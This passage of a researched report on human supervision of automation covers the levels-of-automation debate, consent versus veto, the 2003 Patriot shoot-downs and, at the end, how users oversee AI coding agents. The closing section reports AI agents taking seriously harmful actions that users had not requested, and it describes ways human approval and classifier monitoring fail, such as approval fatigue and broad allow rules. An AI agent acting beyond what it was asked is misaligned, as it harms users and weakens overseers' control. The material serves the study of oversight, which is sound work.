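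Tau measures how consistently results rise or fall as automation increases, but not by how much. If more automation delays the operator by one second in one experiment and by a minute in another, both can have the same tau. A designer therefore can't tell from an average tau of −0.34 how much worse an operator will do.

The last row of the table also covers only complete breakdowns, in which the operator had to do the automation's task by hand. When an operator overlooked a mistake by automation that was still running, the meta-analysis counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness. It therefore does not separately estimate how the degree of automation affects the chance of catching such a mistake, which is often what a supervisor has to do.

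### A possible turning point

Onnasch and colleagues found no clear difference in the strength of the tradeoff between students and experts, between experiments with one task and with several, or between kinds of display. Its strength did seem to depend on whether the experiment compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown.

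Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. They therefore advise designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that operators can take over. They also doubt the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, since they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

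The figure of −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. The two taus were −0.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin research group to which Onnasch and Manzey belonged. The researchers also identified the boundary after seeing the results. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis, and the advice that follows from it is easy to try, but two experiments from one group can't establish it as a general turning point.

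### Students and reactor operators

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else:

- Air Force personnel who planned routes for drones, a job outside their expertise, did worse in routine work with more automation.
- In the drone-scheduling experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the degree of automation had no significant effect on routine performance or awareness.
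- Air traffic controllers showed no significant effect on any measure.
- Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the tradeoff in complex work, but accept that it may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. The four experiments don't provide much evidence against it either. The Air Force experiment had six participants, Cummings and Mitchell tested three people per display, and only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a breakdown.

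In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed older experiments from nuclear power plant simulators. Two of these, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure the software carried out. In one, at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the software. The published statistics suggest that only about six people took part.

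The other experiment is a better test of the objection. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports it in full. Eight licensed crews worked at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. Each crew completed four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of procedure automation.

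A scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. The test took about half an hour and opened and closed 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Then a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as an electrical fault, triggered the relief system while the valve was still faulty. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the fault again.

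| Measure | Effect of more automation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Response time to the failure | Not significant | – |
| Task performance | Not significant | – |
| Workload | Not significant | – |
| Situation awareness | Improved | 0.11 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Got worse | 0.41 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | Got worse | 0.20 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation explained by the degree of automation once other factors are excluded. For situation awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning give 0.30, based on a test for a steady upward trend. The table instead uses 0.11, derived from their overall comparison of the four conditions, because they calculated the other two effect sizes that way. Calculated the same way, the effect size for the result that contradicts the lumberjack effect is smaller than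 those for the two results that support it.

The operators' ratings don't show that supervision got worse, since some of the crew may have disliked the software because it was new to them. But the operators were experienced and had just worked with each version, so their discomfort is at least a reason to look harder for a problem that the performance scores may have missed.

### Was the nuclear experiment a fair test?

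Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues object most importantly that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but here a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software worked properly. They find it plausible that software which helps people manage a fault would help more at a higher degree of automation, as long as the software itself doesn't fail.

They also criticize the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Experienced operators could also have answered partly from general knowledge of the plant.

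The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the whole tradeoff, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance after the failure. Wickens and colleagues add that the operators' ratings deserved more weight because the rating questions addressed the disputed effect most directly.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a statistical power of 0.94). This answers the complaint about sample size fairly well, although a smaller effect could still have gone undetected.

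*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues from three aviation events that the usual definition of automation failure is too narrow. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, a faulty sensor fed the automation wrong information. The automation followed its programming, but the pilots still had to deal with the result. Operators care whether the whole system works, so to them a stuck valve that disrupts an automated procedure is also a failure.

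On this point, Jamieson and Skraaning seem to be right about the word, but Wickens and colleagues seem to be right about the experiment. When the valve stuck, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, so the software stopped. Stopping gives operators a strong hint that something is wrong. The crews might have done much worse if the software had recorded the valve as closed and continued. They also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it can't have surprised them much after the first, even though some crews still failed to find the remedy.

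A 2009 Halden experiment gave the automation much more to do. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases but concluded, after experts had examined them, that the expected loss of performance was absent. However, all the operators worked with highly automated systems, so the experiment had no condition with less automation for comparison.

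Other studies of complex control work don't settle the question. Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation* compared levels of automation in railway signalling. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal running and disruption, and performance at the highest level varied least from person to person. This fits the idea that automation helps people handle problems elsewhere as long as the automation itself keeps working. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure. The higher level reduced workload by one measure and increased it by others, so even the expected benefit depended on the measure used.

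### Kaber's defence of levels

The argument about reactor crews grew out of a wider debate over whether levels of automation are a useful idea. David Kaber, who had run several of the experiments in the meta-analysis with Endsley, opened a 2018 special issue on the subject in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was about whether research methods had fallen behind the rapid automation of cars, trucks and drones.

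Kaber's position is closer to his critics' than the tone of the debate suggests. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation had given conflicting results, and he wanted research to move from artificial tasks to real operating conditions. He also accepted that descriptions of levels matter little for design if nobody can connect them with how people perform. But he thought the levels were convenient and that designers should keep them until somebody offered a replacement.

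In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber restated the need to describe how people respond to different levels of automation, so that researchers can build more detailed frameworks for designers. For example, he wanted to add detail to the scale of driving automation from the engineering society SAE. Wickens thought researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying or elaborating the tradeoff model.

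Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that finer levels would predict better. In a 1998 experiment, they tried to work out the level of automation in six realistic reactor scenarios from records of what the equipment did. They counted how often and for how long controllers, protection systems and automatic programs were active, and in some versions subtracted the operators' manual work. Different formulas could produce almost any classification, because a complex plant contains many automatic devices and there is no obvious way to add them up.

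Airlines ran into the same difficulty. A working group that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2013 found that several airlines had started with policies based on strict levels of automation. But pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system on and off separately, and the combinations don't form a single scale. After experience in service, the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation, which is close to what a delegation interface offers.

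Kaber is right that designers need a way to predict what people will do. The airlines' decision doesn't provide one, but it does suggest that designers should make predictions about a particular function, such as throttle control, and about what happens if that function goes wrong.

### Taking over and noticing

Taking over when automation stops is a different task from noticing when it makes mistakes. Experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the degree of automation can affect one without affecting the other.

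Participants in a simulated submarine job tracked nearby vessels, classified them and marked the point where each would come closest. In one experiment, a low degree of automation gathered and analysed information, while a high degree recommended decisions. The high degree improved performance and lowered workload, and it reduced awareness no more than the low degree did. Participants could also return to manual work when they knew the automation had been switched off. The comparison crossed the supposed turning point between analysing information and choosing an action, but the predicted extra harm did not appear.

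In another experiment, one group had automation that recommended actions, a second had automation that carried them out, and a third had no automation. Late in the task, the automation began to misclassify vessels, which led it to give bad advice in the first group and to act on the wrong classification in the second.

| Compared | Result for automation that carried out actions |
|---|---|
| With no automation | Lower workload |
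| With no automation | No loss of situation awareness |
| With no automation | No loss in later manual performance |
| With no automation | Less accurate classifications just after the failure |
| With recommendations only | People were less likely to detect the failure |

An operator who receives a recommendation has to respond to it, which gives them a chance to notice that it looks wrong. If the automation has already acted, nothing prompts them to look. That would explain why these participants missed the failure even though they had a good general picture of the situation and could still do the job by hand. It also means that an operator can have a good average score for situation awareness without having looked at the one vessel the automation got wrong.

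These were laboratory tasks too, so Jamieson and Skraaning's objection also applies to them, but they may explain part of the disagreement. In the reactor experiment, the automation stopped, and more automation did no measurable harm. In the submarine experiment, the automation continued with a wrong classification, and people were less likely to notice when it also carried out the actions. Nobody has yet tested licensed crews with procedure software that makes a mistake without any warning at different degrees of automation.

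### Changing the degree during the task

The experiments in this dispute assigned people a degree of automation and kept it constant for a session or a scenario. Operators who can change it could be better or worse at catching failures. Someone who has just planned a drone's route by hand probably won't forget it within five minutes of handing over the flying. But operators are likely to hand over more when they are overloaded, which is when they have the least attention left for checking. An experiment with a steady workload would underestimate that risk.

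Being able to take work back from the automation protects operators only against failures they notice. In the submarine experiments, people could do the work well by hand, but this did not help them while they believed the automation was right. A delegation interface with an excellent manual mode may therefore do nothing to help operators notice failures, which is the harder half of the problem.

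The operator also cannot always tell whether a new arrangement is more automated than the old one. Onnasch and colleagues could rank the conditions in their meta-analysis because none of the experiments compared strong automation of an early stage with weak automation of a later one. A supervisor might easily switch from the first to the second, for example by taking the analysis of camera pictures back from the software while letting it propose targets. The meta-analysis cannot be used to predict the effect of such a change.

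A rough calculation is more useful than a general rule. Handing over more is worthwhile if

*time saved > chance of a failure × added chance of missing it × cost of missing it.*

In an invented case, letting the automation act instead of recommend saves 10 seconds per order. The automation fails once in 100 orders, and the operator is 30 percentage points more likely to miss a failure when the automation acts. If a missed failure wastes five minutes, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.3 × 300 = 0.9 seconds per order, and the operator should hand the action over. If it wastes an hour, the expected loss is 10.8 seconds, slightly more than the saving. The saving is trivial if a missed failure could destroy an aircraft or kill someone.

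Researchers have mostly argued about whether more automation raises the chance of missing a failure at all, and have produced no figure for the increase that an operator could put into the formula. The chance of a failure is often uncertain too, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Operators usually have a better idea of how serious a mistake would be. On a reconnaissance flight, an operator could therefore let the automation choose the waypoints, since a poor one wastes a few minutes, but personally choose the building to photograph if an attack may follow.

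## Which approvals, vetoes and displays keep oversight working?

An operator who wants to keep control of a decision, such as which building to photograph, can make the machine wait for consent (Approval) or let it act subject to a veto (Override). These are two of Miller's seven authority settings.

| | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The action doesn't happen | The action happens |
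| What takes the operator's time | Every request | Only the actions they decide to check |
| Likely problem | Delays, or approvals without a proper check | Mistakes that nobody stops in time |

A veto saves the operator time only by letting them skip checks. Checking an action properly takes just as long under either arrangement.

### Enough time to check

Suppose a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking 20 requests an hour would take 30 minutes, but checking 60 would take 90 minutes. An operator with no other duties could check only 40 of the 60. If that operator stayed within the 70% workload limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, there would be 42 minutes for checking, enough for 28 requests, and the other 32 would get no proper check.

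If each action needs the operator's consent, the other 32 requests join a queue that grows every hour, unless the operator approves them unread. If the operator has only a veto, those requests go ahead unread. Approving everything to clear the queue therefore gives no more protection than never using the veto, although the records will show that a person approved each action. The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts in AI products.

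The operator could require their approval only for requests that might do serious harm. If those are a third of all requests, checking them takes 30 minutes. The rest can go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, or go ahead and be reported afterward. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, and a normally harmless request can be dangerous in unusual circumstances.

### What pilots approve

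Even with enough time, people can approve an action without noticing what is wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. The pilots received clearances (instructions from air traffic control) and could refuse what the automation proposed to do in response. Each descent contained a different conflict. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds:

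- **Goal conflict:** the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft.
- **Implementation conflict:** the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect. It does too little, too much, or something different.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they didn't stop the proposed actions. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

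In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes how some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions stored for an approach when the pilot selects a different landing runway. They do this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. The runway changed as the pilot requested, so nothing prompts them to check whether the restrictions were deleted.

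Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the instruments where they expect to see a change. Olson reports that even among pilots who opened the page with the information they needed, nearly a quarter missed the error because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Making approval easier can also remove a useful check. Entering an altitude by hand is tedious, but it gives the pilot a reason to think about the number. When the system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

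Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), links missed conflicts to high trust in air traffic control, as one might expect, but also to low trust in the automation. Distrusting the automation did not make pilots more vigilant, perhaps because those who distrusted it knew less about how it behaved.

The experiment shows that approval from an experienced professional is weak evidence of a successful check. Pilots may do even worse in service, where most clearances are sound and they have less reason to expect a conflict. The experiment did not test a veto, so it can't show that consent is worse than a veto.

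A second approver may not help much. Olson notes that the second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have much the same picture of the situation. Someone with different information, such as an air traffic controller or an airline dispatcher, may be more useful.

### When to step in

With a veto, the operator also has to decide when to act. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied this problem with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher. Under rules proposed for future airspace, aircraft would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. The researchers showed the group a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic, then presented a case in which one aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after starting to climb.

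The controllers considered several responses, each with a drawback:

- Taking control of all the incoming aircraft would overload the controllers and might slow traffic unnecessarily.
- Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would produce too many messages.
- Controlling only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace.
- A general warning would say little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

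They agreed on none of these, and one asked whether they had to do anything at all. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Intervening early is hard to justify because there is little evidence of a problem, but waiting leaves little time to solve it.

Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene. After a close call, they tend to step in sooner. But a successful early intervention removes the evidence that would show whether it was necessary, so they may gradually return to waiting. With an automatic alarm, whoever sets the threshold faces the same problem, and the alarm usually sounds too early or too late.

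The study had a small group discuss a still picture without a time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would intervene too late. A real emergency would probably make the choice harder. In another scenario, the controllers found that they could intervene more simply by telling all aircraft where not to go instead of directing each one. Miller's scheme allows the same kind of instruction.

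A veto also has to stop the machine. Olson describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. The co-pilot had accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, and the pilots tried to continue the landing while the autopilot commanded a climb. In that design, pushing on the control column did not override the autopilot, and the pilots did not realize they had to disengage it.

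A veto is therefore usable only if

*time before the action takes effect > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop it.*

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has two modes, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode requires an operator's consent for each launch. In automatic mode, the operator has a veto: the system fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, traces the automatic mode to an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. That system would have fired at targets at the edge of space, but Patriot operates in crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely.

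Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's descent matched the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a power fault that its pilots didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its screen showed a missile coming straight at it, and the battery's crew fired.

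The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable because the inquiry drew on the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so this case is closer to consent than to a veto. It still shows how little a person may be able to do in a minute. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the Tornado as friendly.

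Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the screen had been right, waiting could have killed the crew. A US Central Command investigation, described in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent.

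Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley says they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, they added a consent step to a system that worked by veto.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

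By contrast, the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that command centre staff "had to quickly launch" against what they believed was an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right about the officer's intention, the order was valid but had an effect that nobody intended, like the "33" that the Strasbourg crew may have entered in the wrong mode. An approval step should therefore state the consequence, for example by having the officer confirm a launch against a particular track.

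An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. The veto was still available after launch, but people who believe they are intercepting a ballistic missile have no reason to use it.

### Why rare mistakes mattered

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the 30-day campaign. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in all, and the other two (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

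An operator deciding whether to approve a launch needs to know how often the system's alerts are wrong, which is hard to judge from its excellent record with ordinary flights. Two mistaken shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but those two made up nearly a fifth of the engagements because enemy missiles were so rare.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this campaign, and recommended more human control. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. Requiring consent from a distant authority can prevent necessary launches as well as mistaken ones.

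When operators have only seconds to act, people have to exercise most of their control beforehand. For the Patriot missile system, that meant deciding what the computer should classify as a missile and when to allow automatic mode. The British inquiry thought the classification criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. Neither measure depends on an operator spotting a mistake at the last moment.

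### Reporting against the plan

Operators need the right information to use consent or a veto well. *Transparency* is how far an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that delegation saves no mental work if the operator has to be aware of all this, and that the act of delegation should determine what the interface reports.

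An order establishes what the supervisor expects, so the interface can confirm that the work is going as expected and, more importantly, report when it isn't. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of an anaesthesiologist who supervises several subordinates. The anaesthesiologist reviews their plans at the start and then receives occasional updates, but only a significant deviation justifies an interruption. For a drone, the agreed plan might include a route, an arrival time and a fuel reserve. The operator would get a brief confirmation at each stage and an alert if the drone was going to arrive late.

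No order covers everything, so a subordinate should also follow background rules and priorities without being told. Miller calls these the *backplane*. Football players, for example, don't need a rule against shooting their opponents. A machine has only the background rules that its designers build in, such as returning to a set point if it loses the control signal. Miller wants designers to connect these rules to plays, so that the pilot gets a warning before starting a play that would use up too much fuel. Miller still expects some surprises when explicit orders combine with background rules.

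Olson and Sarter's findings suggest that the interface should also list any changes the operator did not request. The pilots they studied had trouble noticing when the automation did more than they had asked. A report on whether the runway change succeeded would not include the deleted altitude restrictions.

Reporting against the plan can't reveal that the plan is wrong, and it may come too late if the automation masks a growing problem, as with Bainbridge's sticking valve. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at high altitude. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, so the flight looked fairly normal. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. The warning signs were on the cockpit displays, but the crew would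 have had to look for them and remember the autopilot's limits.

Dekker and Woods recommend that automation report how hard it is working to stay on target, and why, well before it reaches its limits. They also want displays that show what could happen next, in patterns an operator can take in at a glance.

### Does more information help?

Tatasciore and colleagues tested automation transparency in two experiments in which people chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. The automation recommended a vehicle but was sometimes wrong. Every participant worked with low transparency, high transparency, and a setting that let them choose the level.

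High transparency shortened decision times but did not help people use the advice more accurately. When the researchers combined these results with their earlier studies of the same task, however, high transparency increased accuracy and trust, and reduced decision time and perceived workload. This is fairly good evidence for showing more information in this kind of task, though all of it comes from one research group and one simulated job.

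Letting people choose the transparency level was no better than fixing it. They chose high transparency for 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when the decision was riskier. Designers therefore shouldn't count on operators to open the details when the stakes are high. Showing the important evidence by default is probably safer for dangerous actions.

Faster decisions are not always better. Tatasciore and colleagues note that greater transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the automation. If a more transparent display halved the time for each check to 45 seconds, checking 60 requests would take 45 minutes instead of 90. This would be an improvement if operators found the evidence faster, but not if they just agreed sooner. To tell which happened, experimenters need to measure accuracy separately for cases where the automation is wrong.

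*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from 2013 to 2023 and stresses transparency when control passes between pilot and automation. It recommends that the display explain why control is changing and what the system will do next.

### Practice and rehearsal

Patriot crews had met the Army's training standards before the shoot-downs, but those standards did not prepare them well for false alarms. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but their training had not focused on false alarms. According to Hawley's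 2007 study, Army investigators criticized the Army's "rote drills", which taught routines at the expense of judgement.

The Defense Science Board recommended that crews practise with confusing scenarios and surprises, but changing the training was difficult. In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared to test new Patriot software and a larger command centre. It completed the training sessions without reaching the performance goals, and mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still too common in the test.

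By 2017, Patriot training included incidents like the 2003 shoot-downs and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Rehearsing known failures may therefore do little to prepare people for unfamiliar ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because the Army also changed the software and command arrangements, and there was no comparison group.

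Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft type were the least likely to notice when the automation behaved inappropriately, so detection doesn't improve steadily with experience. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. If so, this is a good stage for refresher training. Because full simulators are expensive, Olson proposes desktop programs that reproduce the main cockpit controls and let pilots practise with cases in which the automation misinterprets an instruction.

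Practicing manual control can help a pilot who has to fly after the autopilot stops. It is less useful for intercepting ballistic missiles, because an interception is too fast and complicated for a person to control directly. Operators of the Patriot missile system instead need practice at judging when to doubt the system's classification of a target and predicting what an order will do in each mode.

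## Do these findings carry over to AI agents?

The effects of an order are also hard to predict when the subordinate is an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or command line. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow and fix it may read files, edit code and run programs for hours without further instructions.

Most of the evidence about delegating to these agents comes from programming. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool use by agents on Anthropic's public API. Many of the figures also concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the company is often reporting on its own product.

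### How people hand work to an agent

A developer who wants an agent to add a booking page to a website can control the work at several points:

- **Written instructions.** The developer describes the page in ordinary language. A file kept with the project can hold standing instructions, such as which code libraries to avoid.
- **Permission settings.** The developer can list commands that the agent may always run or never run, or confine it to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.
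- **A plan agreed in advance.** The agent writes out the steps it will take, and the developer changes or rejects them.
- **Approval prompts.** The agent stops before an action and waits for consent.
- **Live monitoring.** The developer watches the actions, or the agent's written reasoning, and interrupts if something looks wrong.
- **Review of results.** The developer reads the changed code, runs tests or tries out the page.

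Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read the transcripts and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

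People who knew the subject delegated more work per message. A message led to about 12 actions in sessions that the model rated as expert and about 5 in those it rated as novice. Miller expected supervisors to delegate more to skilled subordinates, but the supervisor's own knowledge seems to matter too. That knowledge may also help when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the expert ones still ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novice ones. The comparison is slightly circular, because the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and what they asked the agent to verify.

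### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to operate without the user, and distinguish this from its capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it has to consult the user before every step.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | Closest of Miller's authority settings |
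|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request | Recommend |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks | A mixture that varies by task |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, and the user can pause it and request changes | Override, but only through requests |
| Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck or needs consent for a specified action | Approval for those actions, Inform for the rest |
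| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs or shut it down | Inform, with an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A collaborator might assign the reading to the agent and do the data analysis personally, and could edit the agent's plan directly. A consultant who wanted to drop the data analysis would have to ask the agent to rewrite the plan. An approver would see the plan but have no input into it, and the agent would contact the approver when a website required a password.

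Miller attached a setting to each subtask, whereas these roles describe the agent as a whole. A Claude Code user who sends back a plan and then approves individual commands is a consultant during planning and an approver afterwards. A single role therefore omits some of the same detail as a single level of automation.

For regulation, Feng and colleagues propose certificates that give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Using the highest level avoids misleading averages, but it may not be a good measure of risk. They point out that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that can earn money alone. They leave open how to stop users from approving without thinking.

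### What happens to approval prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default was to ask for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, meaning that people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read them, though they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

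Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures carelessness more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind *auto mode*, which automatically checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The published totals imply these results:

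| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few suspicious commands might be a better second check than these testers, who approved a stream of ordinary ones.

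Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles the result of the complacency experiments. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be unusable. At Gusto, which has adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were necessary.

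Evidence from real work points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have used them for different work. Another limitation is that a language model did the grading.

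Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had allowed any program in a language such as Python. Because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule allows almost anything, even though it may look narrow. As with the "33" at Strasbourg, a person can use a short setting and authorize much more than they intended.

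Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with its agents. As people gained experience, the share of sessions in which they approved everything automatically rose from about 20% to over 40%, The Decoder reports. The share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. In Miller's terms, these users move from Approval towards Override. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and an interruption can prevent damage only if the user is watching.

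### What developers do besides approving

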